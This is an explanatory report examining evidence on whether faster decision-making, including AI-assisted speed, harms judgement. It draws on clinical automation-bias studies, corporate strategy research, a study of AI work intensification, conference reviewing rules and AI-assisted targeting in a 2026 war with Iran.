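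This is evidence that people read less once they have made up their minds. The study can't show whether hurrying makes them decide too soon, because the researchers told every student to imagine a busy emergency room and work as quickly as possible, with no comparison group of students who had plenty of time. Reading less also can't explain all the errors, because students chose the disease suggested by the distracting finding almost as often when that finding came at the end (30 per cent of cases) as when it came at the beginning (33 per cent).

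Norman (2026), in *The stories the data can tell*, doubts that the students were biased at all. A history of cancer is real evidence, and a computer that calculated the probabilities correctly would also rate cancer as more likely given that history. Because the researchers deliberately chose misleading findings, the lower scores alone don't establish bad reasoning. But the order of the findings wouldn't affect a correct calculation, yet the students spent less time reading when the misleading one came first. This is better evidence of premature closure than their wrong answers are.

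In an experiment with practising doctors, the wording of a case made more difference than a time limit. Monick and Zhang (2025), in *Cognitive Frame and Time Pressure as Moderators Of Clinical Reasoning*, asked 39 emergency physicians to read about a patient with signs of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Everyone received the same facts, but one version began with the classic signs in textbook terms, such as "hemoptysis", while the other scattered them through the text in plainer words, such as "blood-tinged sputum". Some physicians had a 62-second countdown on the screen. All of them then listed the three diagnoses they thought most likely.

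The wording significantly affected whether physicians listed an embolism at all. The countdown made them work faster but did not significantly affect whether they listed one (P = 0.09), though a study of 39 people could easily miss a moderate effect. Among the 32 who listed an embolism, those with the countdown were more likely to put it first. Embolism was the intended diagnosis, so hurrying may even have helped. Monick and Zhang cite two earlier experiments in which doctors were equally accurate whether researchers told them to be fast or thorough, and another in which time pressure made diagnosis worse.

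Software that summarises a patient's records also determines the wording and order of the facts, which could influence a diagnosis even if the doctor has plenty of time to read the summary.

The results look different when people choose how long to spend on a case. *Reducing misdiagnoses and cognitive errors using virtual patients and automated feedback* analysed 12,400 practice cases and found that medical students spent 9.0 minutes on the patient's history in cases they diagnosed correctly and 6.2 minutes in cases they got wrong. But the students set their own pace, and more conscientious students may both take longer and know more. If so, making the others spend three extra minutes would achieve little.

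### Faster information and earlier commitment

Suppose the test that distinguishes pneumonia from heart failure takes five hours. If a hospital cuts its target for starting treatment from eight hours to four, doctors can no longer wait for the result before choosing a treatment, so they have to guess. If the hospital also buys a machine that does the same test in one hour, they can meet the four-hour target and still know the result. A tighter deadline and a faster test can both reduce the time to treatment, but the deadline makes doctors choose with less information, while the test gives them more by the time they choose.

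*Impact of rapid pathogen detection in ICU patients with suspected pneumonia* (Lai, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports IRISPAT-1, a trial of faster testing in 40 patients on ventilators in a Hong Kong intensive care unit. Doctors had already started antibiotics, because waiting is dangerous for people this ill. They often begin with a drug that works against many kinds of bacteria and change it once they know the cause, but laboratory cultures can take days. Half of the patients also had a genetic test for 18 bacteria and 8 viruses, which gave results within six hours of processing the sample.

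In the study, appropriate treatment meant the narrowest drug that suited the infection, or no antibiotics if the patient had no infection. The median time to reach it was 72 hours with standard care and 7 hours with the rapid test. The test let doctors revise their first decision sooner, though it didn't make them start treatment sooner. Experts who reviewed the cases afterwards concluded that six of the 20 patients who had the rapid test hadn't needed antibiotics, so the right revision for those six was to stop treatment.

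The trial was small, and the patients without the rapid test were sicker at the start, so their higher number of deaths (six compared with one) is weak evidence about the test's effect. Neither the difference in deaths nor the difference in days on antibiotics was statistically significant. Doctors with the rapid results also had a treatment plan that specified what to do after each result, and they followed it for 18 of the 20 patients. The plan may have contributed to the improvement, since earlier trials of similar tests, some without such a plan, had mixed results.

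Early decisions do the most damage when nobody goes back to them. The Hong Kong doctors also decided early, but they expected to reconsider. An emergency department could do the same by giving antibiotics within four hours, recording the diagnosis as "possible pneumonia" and setting a time to review it. Doctors call this pause a diagnostic time-out.

### When the AI is wrong

Some AI tools give doctors information, for example by marking a suspicious spot on a scan. Others offer a diagnosis, which a busy doctor may accept without checking. Much of the research on these tools tests for automation bias.

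In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave radiologists breast X-rays with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. For 12 of the 40 main cases, the rating was deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced were also less accurate when the suggestion was wrong, but the drop was smaller, from 82 to 46 per cent.

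AI errors can mislead even physicians who have been trained to use AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT, which about 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers put serious errors into three of the six suggestions. These physicians scored 73 per cent on average, compared with 85 per cent for those with error-free suggestions.

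Showing sources can make a wrong answer more persuasive. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 46 physicians answered questions about skin disease, then saw an AI system's answer with citations and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 71 to 83 per cent, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When the AI was wrong, physicians who had started with the right answer gave it up in 15 of 23 cases if a citation seemed to support the AI's answer, and in 2 of 25 if none did.

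These three studies report accuracy, not speed. In the Pakistani trial, both groups had the same 75 minutes, so the difference between them can't be due to haste. The suggestions were about the diagnosis itself, so a tool can damage higher-level judgement directly, without speeding anything up. A confident colleague who suggests the wrong diagnosis can mislead a doctor in much the same way.

Wrong suggestions may also affect where people look. In an eye-tracking study described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, radiologists normally found 71 per cent of cancers. When the AI had wrongly marked the images as clear, they found only 39 per cent and spent less time looking at the cancers. They resembled the students who read less after an early clue, except that their clue came from the software.

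### Studies that timed the doctors

Several studies measured time as well as accuracy. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, had nine radiologists look for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on 20 brain scans, with and without AI. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* was a similar study of breast X-rays. Susanto, Lyell and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Cardiovascular Risk Assessment by General Practitioners in Resource-Constrained Indonesian Settings*, asked 102 Indonesian doctors to estimate patients' ten-year risk of heart disease or stroke.

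Two other studies covered open-ended diagnosis, in which the doctor works out what could be wrong from a patient's story. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians who had access to the language model GPT-4 with others who had only conventional resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the times and scores from that trial. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors talked to simulated patients while an AI assistant listened and made suggestions.

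| Study | Task | Time per case without and with AI | Accuracy without and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Finding aneurysms | 179 s, 136 s | 88%, 97% of aneurysms found |
| *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* | Reading breast X-rays | 21 s, 13 s | Detection of cancers down 7%; correct clearing of healthy women up 28% |
| Susanto and colleagues | Estimating heart risk | 73 s, 64 s | 44%, 71% correct |
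| Goh and colleagues | Open-ended diagnosis | 565 s, 519 s (not significant) | 74%, 76% score (not significant) |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | Open-ended diagnosis | 10.7% longer with AI | 62%, 75% with the right diagnosis among up to three |

AI clearly saved time on the narrower tasks, but not on open-ended diagnosis. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a later trial of treatment decisions in which physicians with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer. Doctors need time to read a model's suggestions and check them against what they already think. Newer models have overtaken GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which these trials used, so doctors today might gain more accuracy from the advice, but it wouldn't necessarily take less time to read.

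In the aneurysm study, the three least experienced radiologists worked 28 per cent faster with AI, but its false alarms often swayed them. They confidently dismissed these harmless spots 19 times out of 30 without AI, but only 7 times with it. The three most experienced worked 23 per cent faster with AI and still dismissed the same spots 19 times out of 30, as they had without it. The study's nine radiologists are too few to settle whether speed itself makes people easier to mislead, but knowledge seems to have protected the experts even when they worked faster.

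Doctors in the Indonesian study also used an ordinary risk calculator, which saved as much time as the AI (63 seconds per case) but left their accuracy at 46 per cent, about the same as with no tool. Their assessments were therefore better with the AI because of the content of its advice, not because they worked faster. But the "AI" was a mock-up whose advice came from a general practitioner and three heart specialists, so the study shows how doctors use expert advice, not how well a working system would perform.

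Doctors may have thought less about referral when the AI mock-up recommended drugs, though the evidence is weak. The mock-up didn't say whether to send the patient to a distant hospital for further tests. Doctors got this decision right in 65 per cent of cases without a tool and 57 per cent with the AI. However, the difference wasn't significant in a direct comparison, and the ordinary calculator had no such effect.

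The family doctors in the simulated consultations took longer when they used an AI assistant, but they may still have relied on it too much. When its main suggestion was wrong, 56 per cent of the doctors who could see it gave the same diagnosis, compared with 39 per cent of those who couldn't. This difference could be due to chance (P = 0.09). One of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant, though the people who judged the diagnoses didn't know which doctors had used it.

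The best evidence that faster work can be safe comes from breast cancer screening. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned nearly 106,000 Swedish women to AI-supported reading or to the standard practice of having two radiologists read every scan. AI reduced the radiologists' workload by 44 per cent, and they found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with it, compared with 5.0 without it. Dangerous cancers that were missed and appeared before the next screening were no more common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76.

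A second radiologist may also disagree with the first about what a scan shows. Much of the saved work presumably came from dropping second readings, yet screening got better. Radiologists in such a programme answer the same well-defined question thousands of times, and their mistakes come to light when cancers appear later. A tool of this kind is less help to a doctor deciding whether a breathless patient has pneumonia at all. We also can't tell from the trial's results whether the radiologists spent the hours they saved on harder cases.

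## Do fast organisations decide worse, and where does the time saved by AI go?

Companies that decide on strategy quickly don't generally seem to decide worse, and in fast-changing industries they have often done better than slow ones. In the best-known study, the fastest executives considered more options in a few months than their slower rivals did in a year or more. But a company can also get trapped in a cycle where each hurried decision creates commitments that force the next. At one technology company, employees filled the time AI saved with more tasks, and their colleagues then had to check some of the results.

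### Eight computer companies

In the mid-1980s, makers of small computers faced technology, customers and competitors that could all change within months. *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* (Eisenhardt, 1989) examined ten higher-level decisions at eight of these companies, such as whether to change strategy, develop a new product or form an alliance. If deciding fast meant deliberating less, we would expect the fast companies to have considered fewer options and less information.

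Eisenhardt's team interviewed the top executives of each company, 53 people in all. The interviewers asked what had happened and when, much as a lawyer would in court, and combined the answers into a timeline for each decision. The clock started with the first deliberate action, such as scheduling a meeting or looking for information, and stopped when the company committed itself to act. Four companies turned out to be fast and four slow:

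| | Fast companies | Slow companies |
|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | 1.5–4 months | 6–18 months |
| Options considered per decision | 3.2 on average | 2 |
| Regular operations meetings per week | 2.5 on average | 1 on average |
| Experienced adviser close to the chief executive | at all four | at none |
| Sales at the time of the study | rising at all four | flat at three, falling at one |

One of the fast companies, which Eisenhardt calls Triumph, was losing money when a new chief executive arrived. The new chief's first hire was a database manager to track products in development. Every Monday the executives spent four hours on that week's sales and engineering schedules, and they held regular forums with junior staff so that bad news wouldn't take them by surprise. They weighed whether to adjust the company's strategy, adopt a new one, sell its technology or close the company. Within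 six weeks they had a new strategy, a new product, dates for three product releases, a new budget and a plan for the worst case.

Executives at Omicron, a slow company, faced the same question of whether to change strategy and took a year to answer it. During that year they gave no serious thought to what the new strategy might be, and they took another six months to choose one. By then the board was pressing for an answer, and the chief executive picked a plan he had never discussed with anyone in the company.

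Eisenhardt thinks extra options speed up a decision, because people can judge an option more easily beside another one, become less attached to it, and have something to fall back on. When Zap's preferred partner pulled out of talks, the company's chief executive quickly made a deal with the second choice. The fast teams saved time by analysing each option less deeply.

Eisenhardt found no connection between a team's speed and how much its members disagreed. The fast teams all tried to reach agreement first. If they couldn't, the chief executive heard everyone and then decided, often together with the executive most concerned. On one fast team, executives sometimes argued for options they privately opposed, to give those options a hearing. At Presidential, the slowest company, the executives insisted on consensus, which in practice gave each of them a veto. They settled an argument about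 a new product only after several opponents had left the company.

The study also counts against the idea that routine work drives out planning. The fast executives spent more of their week on routine figures, such as daily bookings, stock and cash, yet they considered more strategic options. Eisenhardt suggests that constantly following these figures gave them a feel for the business, so they had less to find out when a big decision came up. But reading these figures mostly didn't require the executives to act, so it demanded less attention than a list of targets awaiting a commander's approval.

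Most of the fast companies did well afterwards. In the following year, sales rose by 500 per cent at one and by 50 per cent at another. Among the slow companies, Neutron went bankrupt and Presidential's sales fell by 30 per cent. Omicron replaced its chief executive with someone who decided faster, and its sales grew by half, but the new chief executive changed other things too. Alpha, another slow company, became more profitable without deciding faster.

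Eisenhardt herself calls the evidence linking speed to performance "tenuous". Sales were already rising at all four fast companies during the study, so success may have made decisions easier, rather than fast decisions causing success. Executives at a thriving company may also remember their decisions as faster than they were, though questions about dates and events should reduce this problem. And Eisenhardt drew her conclusions from these eight companies, so the same companies can't be used to test those conclusions.

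### Testing the link elsewhere

In 1991, Judge and Miller studied other kinds of industry. Fast deciders again considered many options at once, whatever their industry, but they performed better only where conditions changed quickly. This makes sense, because a company in a slow-moving industry loses little by waiting a month. The results suggest that Eisenhardt's most useful finding, that fast executives can consider more options than slow ones, holds more widely than the link between speed and profit.

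Later results conflict. *Deciding Fast* (Shepherd, Mooi and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2003 study by Baum and Wally in which companies that decided faster grew more and made more profit. But Forbes found in 2005 that new companies whose leaders made fast strategic decisions were less likely to survive.

Shepherd and colleagues thought that researchers had overlooked how forgiving an industry is. In a growing market with plenty of money, a company can usually afford to correct a hasty mistake. In a harsh one, a single mistake may ruin the company, so careful analysis is worth more. They tested this on 117 strategic decisions by British companies, and measured speed and quality using different executives' answers so that one person's opinion couldn't affect both. They found that whether speed went with good decisions depended mainly on how forgiving the industry was, which also markedly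 changed the benefit that earlier researchers had expected from speed in fast-changing industries.

That distinction matters outside business, because in some of the settings where people most want speed, mistakes are hard to undo. A war changes quickly, as the computer industry did in 1984, but a government can't reverse an attack the way a company can withdraw a product. Eisenhardt's results would therefore be a poor guide to how fast a government should decide whether to attack.

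The studies also measure only part of what it takes to change course. *Organizational speed as a dynamic capability* (Dykes, Hughes-Morgan and colleagues, 2019) separates how quickly an organisation recognises a problem, decides what to do and carries out the decision. Eisenhardt timed decisions only from when executives began to act on an issue, so a company that ignored a failing product for two years and then replaced it in six weeks would count as fast. Reframing begins with noticing that the current description of the problem is wrong, and this mostly happens before the period she timed. Eisenhardt does have some evidence that her fast companies noticed problems sooner. For example, Zap began looking for a partner because its computer model predicted that it would run short of cash.

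Carrying out decisions faster also has mixed effects. In the research that Dykes and colleagues review, companies that launch products or respond to competitors faster often perform better, but combining two companies faster after a merger has shown no significant effect on performance. Companies that form alliances faster make less profit, though the reduction is smaller if they form them regularly. The reviewers think companies that form alliances regularly have more chance to learn from each one.

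### The speed trap

*The speed trap* (Perlow, Okhuysen and Repenning, 2002), a 19-month study of decision-making at an internet start-up, concluded that a company's need for speed can come from its own past emphasis on speed, as well as from customers or competitors. Managers usually think the need comes from outside.

An invented example shows how such a loop can work. A start-up has $6 million and spends $300,000 a month, so its money will last 20 months. Its founders believe that the fastest company will win, and in one week they decide to expand to 20 cities. They hire staff, and spending rises to $1 million a month, so the money will now last only six months.

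The founders therefore need new investors within six months, and investors will want to see three months of good results first. That leaves three months to set prices, choose suppliers and open the offices, so the founders make each of these decisions in a day or two. They raise $8 million and promise to be in 40 cities by the end of the year. Spending rises to $2 million a month, so the money will last four months. The deadline has shrunk from 20 months to four, although no competitor has done anything. Because the founders met the last deadline by hurrying, they have more reason to think hurrying works.

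The company in this story never discusses whether 20 cities was a good idea, though nobody decides to avoid the question. In the first week there seems to be no need, and later the company has already hired the staff. The question gets harder to raise with each turn of the loop, because admitting a mistake would alarm the investors whose money the company needs. Dykes and colleagues describe a similar pattern at the start-up that Perlow's team studied, where fast deciding reinforced itself at the expense of what the company decided and eventually of its performance. Shepherd and colleagues add that the start-up went bankrupt.

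Perlow also wrote a book about what people leave unsaid at work, which grew out of 19 months she spent observing Versity.com, an online education company that was apparently the same start-up. According to the Harvard Gazette (2003), Perlow argues that people often avoid conflict to protect their relationships and get work done quickly, but that small silences build up and can end in anything from a minor misunderstanding to bankruptcy. Someone who expects a group to turn against a late dissenter, as the scouts did, may prefer to say nothing.

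One company can show that a speed trap is possible, but not how common it is. Many internet start-ups failed in those years whatever their pace, and nobody can know whether this one would have survived if it had decided more slowly. The diagrams are the researchers' interpretation of what they observed, and another observer might have ordered the causes differently.

### Preparation and earlier commitments

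Eisenhardt's fast companies and Perlow's start-up may both be typical, because they were fast for different reasons. Triumph's executives could decide in six weeks because they already had current figures, several options and an experienced adviser. In the speed trap, a company hurries because of urgency it has created itself, whether or not it has prepared. The difference is like that between a faster test for pneumonia and a tighter deadline for treating it.

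Some of the best evidence for this explanation comes from the slow companies Eisenhardt studied. Alpha took a year to choose a new product. For most of that time its chief executive worked alone on a single idea, which the other executives rejected less than a month before the annual meeting. The chief executive then came up with a different product and imposed it without consulting anyone. Omicron's second decision ended in much the same way. Both companies took a long time overall but rushed the final choice, so the total time a decision takes is a poor measure of how much people deliberated.

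A manager who feels rushed could ask what would happen if the company took another month. If a customer would go elsewhere or a competitor would take the market, the deadline comes from outside, and the main remedy is to prepare better. If the company would only have to break a promise or change its own schedule, it created the deadline itself and may be able to move it. A military staff that has promised its next list of targets by a certain hour could ask the same question.

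The two kinds of speed can overlap, because good preparation can also produce commitments. In its six weeks, Triumph set dates for three product releases and rewrote the company's budget. Eisenhardt counts this as a strength, because linking the strategy to concrete plans showed the executives whether it would work and gave them the confidence to act. But those release dates could have forced hasty decisions a year later. Eisenhardt was unlikely to see one decision force the next, because she followed only one or two at each company, whereas Perlow's team stayed for 19 months.

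Triumph may have protected itself by what one of its executives called "knowing your way out of each decision". It kept the option of selling its technology in reserve, and Zap arranged bank credit in case its alliance failed. A company that can still reverse its last decision has less reason to hurry the next one. This plausibly reconciles the studies, but it rests on nine companies, and none of the studies directly compared prepared speed with self-imposed speed.

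### What employees did with the time AI saved

AI could make either kind of speed more common. It can give executives current figures and extra options, as Triumph's database manager and consultant did. It can also help a company make and pursue more commitments than anyone has time to reconsider. Which effect is stronger depends partly on what people do with the hours they save.

Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye, of the University of California, Berkeley, studied this at an American technology company with about 200 employees. *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* reports their first results. From April to December 2025, they observed the office in person two days a week, followed internal messages and held more than 40 interviews with engineers, designers, researchers and others. The company paid for AI tools but didn't make anyone use them.

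Ye told Counts, who interviewed her for the university, that the project began without a hypothesis about whether AI would reduce work. The researchers asked people to go through their working day, say what they now attempted that they wouldn't have before, and describe how they felt when the day ended.

Employees worked faster, took on more kinds of task and worked during more hours of the day, often without being asked. Product managers and designers started writing code, and researchers took on engineering. People sent the AI instructions over lunch, during meetings or just before leaving their desks, so they lost some of their pauses. They also worked on several tasks at once, for example by writing code while the AI produced another version, and kept switching between tasks to check its work.

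Some of the saved time came out of engineers' time, because they had to review, correct and finish code that colleagues had written with AI, and coach those colleagues. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI saves six designers three hours a week each, which they spend writing code. If each designer's code takes one engineer an hour a week to check, the designers gain 18 hours and the engineer, like the overloaded reviewer in a headquarters, loses six. If that engineer is also the person who thinks about how the whole product should work, the company gets more code but spends less time thinking about what it is for.

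The researchers describe a cycle much like the speed trap. AI made some tasks faster, so people came to expect speed and relied on AI more. They then attempted more, which packed more work into their days. Much of this came from seeing what colleagues were getting done, without orders from managers or pressure from rivals. One engineer had hoped to save time and work less, but told the researchers that "you just work the same amount or even more".

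Even when AI does free up hours, people may be too tired to use them for hard thinking. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes in a blog post how he gets a great deal done by running two or three projects in parallel with AI, but feels almost out of mental energy for the day after an hour or two. This is only one person's experience, but if it is common, measuring the time AI saves will overstate how much deliberation it makes possible.

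The Berkeley study gives good evidence of how people at one company filled their time, but weaker evidence about their judgement. Ranganathan and Ye warn that overwork can impair judgement and lead to mistakes, but they don't report that the company's strategic decisions got worse. They also had no similar company without AI to compare it with. Some of the extra work may have been valuable, since it included tasks people had long wanted to get to.

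One would also expect new work to fill the time saved at a technology company, because there is always another feature to build. Work doesn't expand so easily where the amount is fixed. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, the number of women to screen didn't depend on how quickly radiologists read the scans, so the time AI saved reduced their workload. Similarly, a payroll office that works faster still has the same number of employees to pay. Targeting is more like the technology company's work, because a staff that works faster can usually find more targets to strike.

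A field experiment could measure where the saved time goes better than interviews can. A company could give AI tools to a random half of its teams and compare all the teams' calendars and working hours some months later. For higher-level judgement, the most useful figure would be the hours that senior people spent on questions with no deadline. The company could also count the projects each team stopped, because a team that uses its saved time well should sometimes conclude that a project isn't worth finishing.

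Ranganathan and Ye suggest planned pauses. Before a major decision becomes final, someone would have to offer one argument against it and explain how the decision serves the organisation's goals. Ye says the purpose is that "speed doesn't crowd out reflection". Teams could also review less urgent AI results in batches, so that people have longer stretches without interruption. The researchers base these proposals on what they observed and haven't reported a test of them. If every major decision requires a counterargument, producing one may also become a formality.

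### Twice as many papers to judge

Theoretical computer scientists faced a surge of AI-assisted work in 2026 and changed their rules in response. At the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in the field, experts read the submitted papers and choose the best. STOC received about 800 submissions for each of its 2025 and 2026 meetings. Its committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, and STOC's public list contained 1,665.

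In *Explaining the New Policies*, the STOC committee explains its worry that AI tools let people solve important open problems without understanding the problem, the field or why anyone wants a solution. These people probably couldn't say what researchers should study next, which is a higher-level judgement. The committee also feared that it would be unable to discuss so many papers properly, and that audiences would sit through talks by people who couldn't answer basic questions about their own results.

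Discussion was at risk because the load on the 99-member committee rose from about 8 papers per member to 17, and each paper needs more than one reader. Outside reviewers share the work, but the committee still has only 13 weeks between the submission deadline and the announcement of its decisions. Other conferences have grown too. Submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, rose from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year, and its organisers responded by limiting each author to 20 papers, or to one if the author had never published at a major conference.

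STOC limits each author to five submissions. It makes all submissions public and shows reviewers the authors' names, which it had hidden since 2023. Its call for papers requires a 20-to-30-minute video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may use AI if they disclose it, so the committee is trying to speed up reviewing as well as limit submissions.

A limit per author restricts a few people who submit dozens of papers, but not many people who submit one or two. Even with the limit, 333 people working alone could have produced all 1,665 submissions. The video requirement applies to everyone, so someone who generated a paper with a few prompts still has to learn it well enough to explain it on camera. Watching every video would take nearly 700 hours, but STOC's *Author Video Instructions* don't require reviewers to watch any, and allow them to reject a paper for a poor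 talk alone.

The video puts much of the extra work on the person who submits the paper, whereas a pause before each decision takes time from the person who decides. A headquarters could similarly require whoever nominates a target to explain in person what destroying it would achieve. That would improve nominations but also slow them down, and it would make no sense when the target is a missile launcher about to drive away.

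The rules also have drawbacks. *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog by two computer scientists, warns that judging people by a video could hurt non-native English speakers. The limit of five could hurt students whose supervisor works on many papers. STOC's committee calls all the rules experiments and plans to keep the ones that work. A doubled workload doesn't prove that the committee will choose worse papers. The committee could test this by giving some papers to two separate groups of reviewers and checking whether they agree less often than in earlier years.

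Limits at one conference also don't remove the reason for writing so many papers. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, points out that university departments were counting papers long before AI made them easy to produce. He recommends guidelines from a group of theory faculty who want hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, and to test more thoroughly whether the candidate understands them. If departments followed this advice, a fourth paper would do little for a young researcher's career, and the researcher might spend the time improving the first three.

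Understanding may be falling behind in mathematics generally. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results at once. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that people had apparently understood almost none of the proofs. One of the proofs, which a computer has checked, is of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous claim about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. Dana Moshkovitz, a theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI. But when she asked a model what one of the paper's main constructions achieved, it assembled an answer from statements scattered across the text. One future she imagines is "heavenly" for mathematicians with creative ideas, because AI could help them check and carry out those ideas.

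## What happened when AI sped up the choice of military targets?

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, with help from AI. Nine months later the war had not ended. Press reports give good evidence that outdated intelligence and ignored warnings led to a strike on a school, and some evidence that haste contributed. They don't establish that fast targeting made American leaders think less about what the war was for, although at least one former official believes it did.

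### From detection to strike

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven software in exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Soldiers practised finding possible targets, identifying and locating each one, discarding any that would be unlawful to attack, and ranking the rest. They then got permission to strike, assigned the targets to firing units, fired, and checked the damage.

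Most of this used to be slow because the information was scattered. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* quotes Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran the project, saying people spent about 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. A Pentagon official recalled staff moving detections by hand between eight or nine computer systems.

Maven brings its data together on one map. By 2024, the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources. Image-recognition software draws a yellow box around a possible target in satellite or drone pictures. The user selects the target, compares the distance, fuel and time for each aircraft or missile that could reach it, and orders the strike from the same screen. This shortens the searching, matching and paperwork. Maven helps with the legal and factual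 checks mainly by gathering the evidence, since a person still has to read it and decide whether to believe it.

If Cukor's figures are right, the software could free a lot of time for thinking. Suppose a target takes 100 minutes, with 97 spent collecting data and 3 on analysis. If software cuts the collecting to 7 minutes, the staff can finish in 10 minutes, ten times as fast as before. Or they can spend 13 minutes on analysis, more than four times as long, and still finish in 20 minutes, five times as fast as before.

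The army's published ambitions were mostly about speed. After about 20 people in the corps had matched the 2,000-person targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, army leaders hoped that firing units would one day choose or dismiss 1,000 targets an hour. If 20 people shared those decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per target. Probasco also reports that the corps's commander, General Michael Kurilla, judged the developers by how efficient targeting became rather than whether they finished planned features on time. That is a good way to develop software, but targeting exercises couldn't show how the software affected thinking about strategy.

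### The opening of the Iran war

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by the Air Force officer Patricia Brennan, puts the American total at more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. The pace on the first day was roughly three times that.

CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) puts the tempo at more than double that of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the software, because the number of strikes also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are within range. The Americans had also spent several years developing potential targets in Iran, so they didn't have to find all of the first day's targets that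 day.

Accounts of what Anthropic's language model Claude did inside Maven also differ. The Decoder says that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The difference matters for deciding who is to blame for an error, but less for crowding out, since the staff got more possible targets sooner either way.

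Meanwhile, Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon, which wanted a contract allowing "any lawful use" of Claude. Anthropic insisted on keeping restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. A ban on fully autonomous weapons would not prevent haste errors or crowding out in a system where a person approves every strike.

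The first day's bombing killed one of its targets, Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. In a count of targets struck, he counts the same as a radar station. But killing a head of state affects who will succeed him, whether the successor can negotiate, and how the war might end. Khamenei's son now leads Iran. A decision like this calls for higher-level judgement, but staff working quickly through a list of targets might treat it like any other.

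### The school in Minab

Another of the first day's strikes hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a UN fact-finding mission reported that two American cruise missiles killed 157 people there, including 123 children. The mission also found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. Iranian state media put the toll at 182.

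The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside the base's perimeter. A wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to an analysis of satellite images cited by Air Force Times. The school also had its own website. But the US Defense Intelligence Agency hadn't updated its records, and a preliminary military inquiry blamed the outdated information, according to news reports summarised in Just Security.

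Reporters have described two missed chances to correct the mistake. The Decoder, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that an analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and wrote a note, but nobody involved in the strike saw it because the computer systems weren't connected. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* relays a CNN report about a later chance. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform displayed warnings to reverify old intelligence, and that people ignored them for "expediency".

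Ignoring a warning to save time is a mistake caused by haste. The lost note is different, because it had existed for more than six years, and a slower staff using the same disconnected systems might have missed it too. The target also didn't require a quick decision, since a school doesn't move and the attackers chose the date of the war. They may have wanted surprise, but analysts could have checked the site again in any of the preceding weeks.

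They did have a lot to check. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* relays a *Washington Post* report that officials added hundreds of locations to potential target lists in the weeks before the attack. In The National's *AI at war in Iran* (March 2026), Noah Sylvia of the British research institute RUSI said the faster tempo put commanders under more pressure to create targets quickly. This resembles the overloaded reviewer in the queue example.

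A higher-level decision may also have been one of the causes. The *New York Times* reported that Trump had made Iran's navy a top target of the war, whereas the Defense Intelligence Agency had long concentrated on Iran's missiles and on other countries, including China and North Korea. If so, his decision suddenly made old records about naval bases important, when the people who maintained them had been working on something else.

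O'Connor (2026) writes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that press reports citing American officials also blame over-reliance on AI. But the sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people. Semafor points out that human reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military. Comparing old and new satellite pictures would have shown new walls and a separate entrance, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for such a comparison.

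Outlook India reported in September 2026 that Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision but that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had in this strike, according to The Next Web. The retired American general David Petraeus also believes a human made the final decision. This is probably true, but that person may not have had the time or information to refuse.

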